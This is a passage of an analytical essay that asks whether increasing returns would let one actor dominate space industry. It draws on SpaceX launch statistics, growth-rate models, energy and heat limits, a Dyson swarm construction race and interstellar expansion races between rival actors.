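Launch is the part of the space industry where one company, SpaceX, has already pulled far ahead. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) attribute this lead to reusable rockets, learning-by-doing and vertical integration (SpaceX owns several stages of the business).

Reusable rockets were worth developing only if they flew often, but customers would not buy many launches while prices were high. SpaceX solved this long-standing problem by creating its own demand. It built Starlink, a satellite internet network that needs thousands of satellites and accounted for 72 percent of the company's launches in 2025.

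Marcuzzi and Terzi describe a loop in which frequent launches build experience and reduce costs, making Starlink cheaper to expand. Subscribers then pay for further development. Starlink made a profit of about $4.4 billion in 2025. The average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit fell from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to less than $4,000 by 2025.

SpaceX's share of the launch industry depends on the measure. By number of launches, its Falcon rockets accounted for about half of the world total in 2024. They flew 134 times, according to The Space Review's *Beyond launch*, and Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) counts 271 launches worldwide that year.

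| Measure | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|
| World launches, 2024 | 49% |
| World mass to orbit, 2014 | below 10% |
| World mass to orbit, 2025 | close to 80% |
| US mass to orbit, 2025 | 94% |

SpaceX also has close to 10,000 satellites in orbit and probably operates well over half of the world's active satellites. Stanford University puts the world total at about 11,000 in 2025, but that total is rising too quickly to calculate an exact share from figures with different dates.

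These figures show that SpaceX dominates but not why, because Marcuzzi and Terzi measured market shares and not how SpaceX's costs changed with its output. A rising share could result from their feedback loop or from a company simply being better than its competitors. In China, state-owned CASC held 93 percent of the domestic market in 2025 without a reusable orbital rocket in service. Its near-monopoly comes from government policy, so high concentration alone is poor evidence of increasing returns.

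### Government contracts, management and slow rivals

Government money was important to SpaceX, especially early on. The Space Review lists $396 million from NASA to develop cargo transport and a later $2.6 billion contract to carry astronauts. But Boeing got most of the $6.8 billion that NASA's crew programme awarded. Public money helped SpaceX pay to develop its rockets, but it doesn't by itself explain why SpaceX outgrew a competitor with a larger contract.

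Better management is a more plausible rival explanation. The Space Review reports that SpaceX makes 80 percent of its components itself, while its American competitor United Launch Alliance relies on more than 1,200 suppliers. It also puts the price of a SpaceX radio at $5,000, compared with an industry standard of $100,000. The article gives no source for many of its figures, but if they are roughly right, SpaceX had an efficiency advantage that did not depend on its size.

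The timing also supports this explanation. SpaceX launched less than a tenth of the world's mass to orbit in 2014, the year before it landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015. If larger firms always had the strongest reason to develop reusable rockets, an established company should have done it first. Increasing returns may have helped SpaceX keep its lead, but they do not explain how it gained that lead.

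Competitors were slow to follow. Blue Origin first launched its reusable New Glenn rocket in January 2025 and landed a booster that November, nearly ten years after SpaceX first did so. Two Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but both lost their boosters while trying to land them. In June 2026, Marcuzzi and Terzi described Blue Origin as trying to achieve reusability and put SpaceX's lead at around ten years. Landing a booster is only the first step, because the savings come from flying it many times.

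A ten-year lead can make a firm dominant even with ordinary exponential growth. If two companies follow the same path ten years apart and both grow by 23 percent a year, the leader stays about eight times as large and produces 89 percent of their combined output. SpaceX could therefore owe much of its share to competitors that were slow to start, without any increase in growth rates.

The explanations overlap. Competitors with few launches have less to gain from reusable rockets, so SpaceX may have slowed their investment by taking their customers. Separating the effects of size from those of good management would require comparing costs across companies with similar rockets but very different launch rates, and there are too few such companies today.

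### SpaceX's growth has slowed

Increasing returns in the growth equation would make SpaceX's percentage growth rise with its size. Its launch record shows the opposite.

| Year | Falcon launches | Launches added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | | |
| 2022 | 61 | 30 | 97% |
| 2023 | 96 | 35 | 57% |
| 2024 | 134 | 38 | 40% |
| 2025 | 165 | 31 | 23% |

SpaceX's annual launch count rose by 30 to 38 each year from 2021 to 2024, even as the count more than quadrupled. Growth by a constant amount corresponds to an *ε* of about −1. Four years of data are too few to establish a law, but they show no sign of acceleration.

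Nearly all of the growth in launches from 2024 to 2025 came from Starlink, which accounted for 89 launches in 2024 and about 119, or 72 percent of the total, in 2025. The remaining launches numbered 45 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Cheap, frequent launches had not yet produced much growth in launches for outside customers.

The mass SpaceX sent to orbit probably grew a little faster than its number of launches, because Starlink flights carry heavier loads than average and their number rose by 34 percent. If the average load for each kind of flight stayed the same, total mass rose by between 23 and 34 percent. Heavier satellites or fuller rockets would change this estimate, and one year of growth is not enough to tell whether the rate is rising.

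SpaceX may still be learning even though its growth has slowed. The Space Review estimates that a kilogram costs SpaceX $857 to $1,600 to launch, while customers pay $3,543. If so, much of the savings from lower costs goes to profit instead of lower prices and more launches. SpaceX's much larger Starship rocket could also suddenly increase the mass the company launches, and orbital data centres could create new demand, as Starlink did. But either could cause a single jump without making growth depend on size.

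SpaceX could keep gaining market share even if its growth rate never rises, so a rising share is not evidence of superexponential growth. If it started with 80 percent of the market and grew by 23 percent a year while its rivals grew by 5 percent, it would reach 99 percent after about 20 years.

A large market share does not guarantee permanent dominance. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India companies, which European governments allowed to trade and govern overseas. The Dutch company's share of European shipping around the Cape of Good Hope peaked in the 1710s, and the company was effectively bankrupt when the state took it over in 1795.

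### What rockets built on Earth cannot show

SpaceX builds its rockets in factories on Earth, using workers, metal, electronics and machine tools from a world economy far larger than the company. A Falcon 9 cannot build another Falcon 9, so launches help SpaceX expand only by earning money from customers. When it runs out of paying customers, its growth slows, even if its rockets keep getting better.

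A self-replicating lunar industry would not need more subscribers before building another smelter, and its workforce could grow with its factories, so the slowdown in SpaceX's growth is weak evidence that such an industry would also slow down. SpaceX's learning does not show that a lunar industry would accelerate either, because SpaceX has never had to make all of its own chips, motors and machine tools. Launch records cannot show how the time needed to copy an entire industrial system changes as it grows.

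The launch market, like the molecular models, may lead us to overestimate how completely a leader would displace its rivals. When a customer chooses SpaceX, another launch company loses the order and may no longer be able to afford its factory. But B's smelters on the Moon could keep running no matter how fast A grew.

SpaceX's position could matter much more while lunar industries still import parts from Earth. If A owned the only rocket that could deliver those parts cheaply, it could delay B's shipments or charge B more for them. A could then win by controlling the supply line, even if neither lunar industry had increasing returns.

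Governments would have ways to respond. Marcuzzi and Terzi recall a dispute in which President Donald Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. SpaceX's chief executive then threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which the United States relied on to reach the International Space Station. Each side could hurt the other because each depended on the other. B could escape that kind of dependence by developing its own rockets or by making its last imported parts on the Moon.

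## Physical limits, and whether a lead outlasts growth

Even if A and B could each make every part they needed, physical limits would eventually stop their growth from accelerating, and then stop it altogether. A limit on how fast they can grow caps how large A's lead can become. Whether that lead lasts depends on what A and B run out of and whether they run out at the same time.

### How fast a power supply can reproduce

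A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If an industry put all of its energy into building more power systems, its growth rate could not exceed

$$g \le \frac{1}{T_{\text{payback}}}$$

The short-lived solar power system described earlier pays back its energy in about ten days, so it can double at most once a week. It doubles only every 16 days or so, because smelters and factories also take energy and time to build.

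Thermodynamics limits how much better technology can shorten the payback time, because extracting a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every process in the solar power system reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from about ten days to three and a half.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in open space continuously receives 1,361 watts per square metre (the IAU's standard value), while a good site on Earth receives about 200, averaged over day and night. A thin plastic panel that takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make would generate that much energy in about 28 hours on Earth. In space it would take about four hours, assuming the panel survived there and ignoring wiring and transport. The factories would then matter far more than the panels, because an aluminium smelting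 cell has to run for 16 days before it has processed as much energy as it took to build, and a power electronics plant has to run for about 150 days.

If 16 days is the fastest possible doubling time, a three-week lead could give A at most about 71 percent of the total, however strong the feedback.

### Heat, scarce elements and distance

Nearly all the energy an industry uses turns into heat, which can escape in a vacuum only as radiation. Radiated power is proportional to surface area and to the fourth power of absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature allows 16 times the power, which is only four doublings. Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, according to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. At that temperature the planet's surface could radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is 22 doublings above present human energy use. The Sun's full output is 44 doublings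 above present use, so an industry would have to spread over a larger area to use the rest.

Scarce elements are a less definite limit. On Earth, building enough of the short-lived solar panels to supply 100 terawatts, about five times present energy use, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Tin would run short at about ten times that level. But seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs could probably do without caesium. Binder argued in an interview with Forethought that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. Scarcity may still lower *ε*, as worsening ores do.

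Transport delays have a similar effect. On Earth, the solar power system could still double in ten days to a month even if materials spent 12 days in transit at every step of the supply chain. Journeys between planets take months or years, so they would slow growth far more.

### Separate ceilings and a shared pool

Suppose that A and B each have their own ceiling, *P*, on how large they can grow. A simple way to add this to the growth equation is

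$$\frac{dY_A}{dt} = k\,Y_A^{1+\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac{Y_A}{P}\right)$$

with the same equation for B. A slows down as it approaches its ceiling, while B follows the same curve three weeks later. When A reaches 90 percent of the ceiling, B may be thousands of times smaller. Three weeks after that, B reaches 90 percent too. The ratio between them rises, peaks and returns to one. If B's ceiling is higher than A's, B ends up larger.

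Now suppose that both draw on a single pool:

$$\frac{dY_A}{dt} = k\,Y_A^{1+\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac{Y_A+Y_B}{P}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the same for both actors, so scarcity slows them equally. Scarcity changes how long A takes to reach a given size but not how large B is at that point, so the earlier ratio formula still holds. When the pool runs out, both stop growing and their shares stay fixed.

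The table shows A's final share from a 51:49 start, assuming the pool is a billion times the rivals' combined starting size and the initial doubling time is one year.

| *ε* | Shared pool | Shared pool, no doubling faster than 16 days | Equal separate ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 71% | 50% |
| 1/3 | over 99.9% | 71% | 50% |

With weak feedback, the pool runs out before A has gained much. With strong feedback, the result depends on whether growth reaches its speed limit before the pool runs out. At *ε* = 1/3, doubling times would fall to 16 days after only about 12,000-fold growth, and A's share would level off long before the pool was empty.

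A treaty that reserved half the Sun's light for each actor would replace the shared pool with two equal ceilings, and B would eventually catch up. The treaty could come quite late, because the two industries take up half the pool in their last doubling and seven-eighths of it in their last three.

Shares also stay fixed only if each actor keeps its orbits and metal when its equipment wears out. If every worn-out collector instead freed its orbit and metal for whoever built there next, competition would continue without any net growth, as in the molecular reactor, and A would eventually take everything, even with an *ε* of 0.1.

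### The Grabbing New Resources Argument

Technology is the clearest example of separate ceilings. A country that has the best possible designs can't improve them, while others can still catch up. In Forethought's essay on national economies, Davidson asks how a leader could prevent this and calls the answer the Grabbing New Resources Argument.

Suppose the United States is far ahead in technology and produces 90 percent of world output. If no country claims new resources, US growth eventually stops, other countries catch up, and the US share falls. But if every country claims space resources in proportion to its output while the US share is still 90 percent, the other countries together get only a tenth of the sunlight and ore. The US lead then becomes permanent, though no larger, because the others will have fewer resources to use even once their technology is as good.

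The timing of the claims therefore matters a great deal. With equal separate ceilings, an *ε* of 1/3 and no limit on speed, A's share would begin at 51 percent, rise above 99.9 percent and fall back to 50 percent. It would stay above 90 percent for only about five weeks. Proportional claims would preserve a near-monopoly if made during those weeks, but a near-tie if made at the start.

The claims would enlarge a lead only if moving first brought some further advantage. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Other countries might insist on their share if they expected the leader to dominate them otherwise. But the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or it might gain advantages from getting there first that size alone would not bring. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all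 contest plausible but leaves the question unsettled.

Much depends on what counts as a claim. If an actor has to cover an asteroid with working machinery before others recognise its ownership, claims will roughly follow industrial size. If landing a small marker is enough, an actor with 51 percent of industry and a three-week lead could claim nearly everything before its rival arrived. The second rule would produce a winner without any increasing returns. (Blocking a rival's launches would too, but that is a matter of force, and Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that debris probably could not do it.)

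### A race to build a Dyson swarm

Sunlight is the largest energy resource in the solar system, and the usual proposal for collecting it is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how an automated industry could build one by taking Mercury apart. Lightweight mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with 3.9 kilograms of mirror per square metre, the same mass as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

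In the simulation, construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight they collect becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that energy launches material into space. Turning the material into working collectors takes five years, after which the new collectors send energy back to launch more material. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Because processing takes five years, the last collectors would start work after about 36 years.

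The delay limits this growth much more than the energy does. At Mercury's distance, one square kilometre collects about 9 gigawatts, enough to launch 34 kilograms a second under these assumptions. In five years that comes to about 5 million tonnes, which would make roughly 680 square kilometres of new mirrors. With these numbers, the earlier formula for construction lags gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months. If processing took one year instead of five, the swarm would double about every ten weeks.

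Growth in this model is essentially exponential, with *ε* at zero. A three-week head start would make A's swarm only about 6 percent larger than B's. But in a later adaptation of the model to a race between rivals, the first actor's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. A rival starting four years late would need an initial investment about 80 times as large to draw level, for instance $40 billion instead of $500 million. Building that much equipment could take so long that the rival fell further behind.

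That gap comes from the length of the delay and is not evidence of increasing returns. The leader's area triples each year on average for four years, then less than doubles in the fifth, so its growth is slowing. The comparison also assumes that the latecomer pays the original price. If collectors had become cheaper in the meantime, or the latecomer could copy a working design, catching up would cost less.

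A swarm would matter long before it was complete. If it intercepted a thousandth of the Sun's output and converted it at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one-third, it would provide nearly 7 billion times the Energy Institute's figure for human energy supply in 2025. If the swarm doubled every eight and a half months, its owner would reach this point about seven years before finishing it.

In an online discussion of the adaptation, its author expected a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, and Kokotajlo, commenting as kokotajlod, asked what justified either limit. If a million-tonne colony doubled every month, it could consume Mercury's mass in about four years. Kokotajlo also doubted that rivals would start years apart, because anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could build it on Earth too. Every faction with the technology would therefore already be racing,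 and none would knowingly wait a year. The author replied that a weaker country might still win by investing heavily in space while others concentrated on Earth.

The author also thought that a first mover might pass off its early work as asteroid mining, since thin collectors turned edge-on would be almost invisible from Earth. Another commenter pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that an effort larger than the Apollo programme would be needed to develop it and would be hard to hide. This is a strong objection to a secret start in the near future, but a weaker one if a company already has a large mining business in space and begins to build more panels.

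Another objection was that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone built a swarm. Human energy use can double 13 times from its present level before it equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At *ε* = 1/3 and with no spillover, an actor that starts twice as large as its rival needs about 11 doublings to reach a 99 percent share, which is just within that limit. An actor that starts with a 51:49 lead needs 24 doublings, which is well beyond it, so space matters most when the race on Earth is close.

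### Waste heat and the last stage of construction

The final years of the Mercury plan would produce enormous heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of the Sun's output went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. The table shows how long it would take to supply the energy to pull Mercury apart if the surface stayed at a given temperature, assuming each joule spent on lifting produces one joule of heat.

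| Surface temperature | Time to disassemble Mercury |
|---|---|
| 4,000 K | about 50 years |
| 3,000 K | about 170 years |
| 2,000 K | about 850 years |
| 1,000 K | about 14,000 years |

If, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, these times would be about nine times longer. Once the surface was as hot as the machinery could tolerate, the launch rate could no longer rise, and growth would be linear at best.

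An industry could avoid most of this problem by using less of Mercury. Removing 1 percent of its mass takes less than 2 percent of the energy, which would shorten the 850 years to about 14. The mirrors would have to be a hundred times thinner, but Armstrong and Sandberg already expected them to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. Another source is asteroids, which have much weaker gravity and, because they are spread out, can radiate far more heat for their mass. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so it too would require very thin mirrors.

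The heat limit could reverse a lead. If A had committed to Mercury and B to the asteroids, A's growth might stall while B's continued. If both mined Mercury, they would share its limited capacity to radiate heat, so the more one used, the less the other would have.

An actor that completes a swarm of solar collectors can still lose its sunlight, because a rival can build closer to the Sun and shade it. At half the distance, a complete shell needs only a quarter of the area, but each square metre receives four times the sunlight and has to shed the extra heat. The advantage therefore goes to the actor whose collectors tolerate the most heat, which may not be the one that started first. Shares of sunlight would stay fixed only if the actors had enforceable rights to it.

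### Between the stars

Once an industry uses all the Sun's output, its next doubling requires another star, and the nearest is more than four light-years away. An industry that had been doubling every two weeks would have to wait at least four years to double again.

From then on, the speed of light limits growth however good the technology is. Probes travelling at speed *v* can have reached only the stars within a distance *vt*, so the resources available after time *t* are at most

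$$\frac{4\pi}{3}\,\rho\,v^3 t^3$$

where *ρ* is the amount of resources per unit of volume. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses an example with 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light-year. At close to the speed of light, an industry could reach about 17,000 such systems in the first century, or 14 doublings. The second century would bring only three more doublings, and the third fewer than two.

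Growth with the cube of time corresponds to an *ε* of −1/3, so a relative lead in size shrinks. Suppose A and B expand in different directions at the same speed, but A starts a year earlier. After B has expanded for ten years, A is 1.33 times as large as B. After a hundred years the ratio is 1.03, and after a thousand it is 1.003.

If A and B expand into the same region, A reaches every star a year before B. If arriving first brought permanent ownership, A would get everything and B nothing, and A's advantage would come from ownership instead of compounding. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system, because the owner could destroy its resources first. That threat might not deter an attacker with a motive other than profit.

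Even then, the first to launch need not be the first to arrive. A probe that leaves later by a delay *d* still wins over a distance *L* if

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

where *v*₁ is the speed of the earlier probe and *v*₂ the speed of the later one. Over 100 light-years, at nearly the speed of light, B could make up a three-week delay with probes only 0.06 percent faster. Over a billion light-years, an increase in speed of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for.

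Faster probes take more energy, so the actor with more resources at launch has the advantage. If both sides can see each other's plans, the richer one can send an equal probe to every target at a higher speed and arrive first everywhere. Sandberg concludes that the richer side would shut the poorer one out completely. Secrecy gives the poorer side a chance, because that side can concentrate its energy on a few fast probes to targets its rival doesn't expect. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Once both sides reach that limit, they can't safely use extra energy to go faster, and the winner may depend on whose probes survive the journey.

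A better order of expansion can also overturn a large lead. In one of Sandberg's examples, group 1 has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, which arrive after 240 years. Group 2 cannot match their speed with its smaller share and would need 361 years to get there directly. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It must spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources. Group 1 could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

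Over the largest distances, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away faster than a slow probe can follow. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion. If A had the faster probes and B's could never exceed half the speed of light, A could hold most of those 4.1 billion galaxies without defending them, because B could never reach them.
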